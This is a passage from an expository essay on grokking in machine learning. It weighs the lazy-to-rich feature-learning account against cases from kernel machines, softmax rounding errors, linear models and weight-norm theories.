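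3. Replace M with the square root of this average, and fit again.

In Mallinar and colleagues' work on modular arithmetic with p = 61, the training loss was zero at every iteration. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations, then rose sharply to 100%. The test loss was also flat at first, even when measured only on the output for the correct answer, so the jump, unlike the one in linear regression, isn't an artefact of using accuracy as the measure.

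Meanwhile, M was improving steadily. For addition, its entries linking the first number to the second became constant along diagonals, so each entry depended only on how the two numbers combine. Two measures of this progress improved almost linearly from the early iterations. Mallinar and colleagues also gave ordinary kernel machines random features with the same diagonal structure, and the machines learned the task easily. This is good evidence that the features caused the jump.

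This case supports half of the lazy-to-rich account. The first fit uses a fixed kernel and fails on new pairs, and features learned later solve the task. But training has no lazy phase, because the kernel changes right after the first fit and there are no network weights that could stay near their initial values.

The algorithm can also change its features without training error. It updates them based on how the fitted function responds to its inputs, so the leftover error that weight decay causes is only one way to keep features changing.

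### Rounding errors in the softmax

A computer's limited precision can also keep test accuracy flat. According to *To Grok Grokking*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors in the softmax explain why networks fail to grok without regularization. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the correct answer's score leads a single competitor by about 17, its computed probability is exactly 1 and its score gets no further gradient. Training can then stall whether or not the network is lazy. If weight decay later shrank the lead enough, learning could resume and produce the usual grokking curve. Repeating the run in 64-bit arithmetic, where the lead has to reach about 37, would test whether rounding caused the delay. Rounding in the softmax can't explain grokking with squared error, and Beck and colleagues stress that their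 logistic model doesn't need numerical errors to grok.

### Sufficient but not necessary

The best reply to these cases is that a lazy-to-rich transition is a sufficient cause of grokking but not a necessary one. Kumar and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about delayed feature learning after finding that their Transformer departed from its linearization early. If other causes exist, a linear model that groks doesn't refute the account.

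But if we accept the reply, we can no longer infer the cause of grokking from the curve alone. Linear models can also reproduce the late jump, the 1/(ηλ) scaling, the effect of large initial weights and the long delays near a critical dataset size. To attribute a particular case to feature learning, researchers have to measure the features.

Even that may not be conclusive when two processes run at once, as in Kim's modular addition network, where weight decay was removing the effects of the initial weights while the features were changing. One could test this by removing the weight component that affects only predictions on new data, as soon as the network has fitted its training data. If test accuracy rose immediately, the network would not have needed further feature learning. Kim tried this kind of intervention only in the linear model.

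The reply also means that the account cannot replace weight-norm theories. In ridge regression, shrinking weights alone cause the delay, so at least some cases of grokking need a weight-norm explanation.

A lazy start is sufficient for grokking only if the network later learns features that suit the task and has enough data for those features to generalize. Montanari and Urbani's lazy network never learned the hidden direction, and in Lyu and colleagues' misgrokking example, leaving the kernel regime made predictions worse. With these conditions added, the claim that a lazy start is sufficient becomes nearly true by definition.

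The account's prediction about the output scale α keeps it from being empty. Suppose a linear model trains by gradient descent on squared error without weight decay. If the experimenter subtracts the model's initial output and divides the learning rate by α², changing α doesn't change the model's predictions at any step, because the weights move 1/α as far and the output is multiplied by α. The model's grokking delay therefore can't depend on α. Kumar and colleagues used these settings for polynomial regression and for their two-layer modular addition network, and in both the delay grew with α, which can't happen if the features stay fixed.
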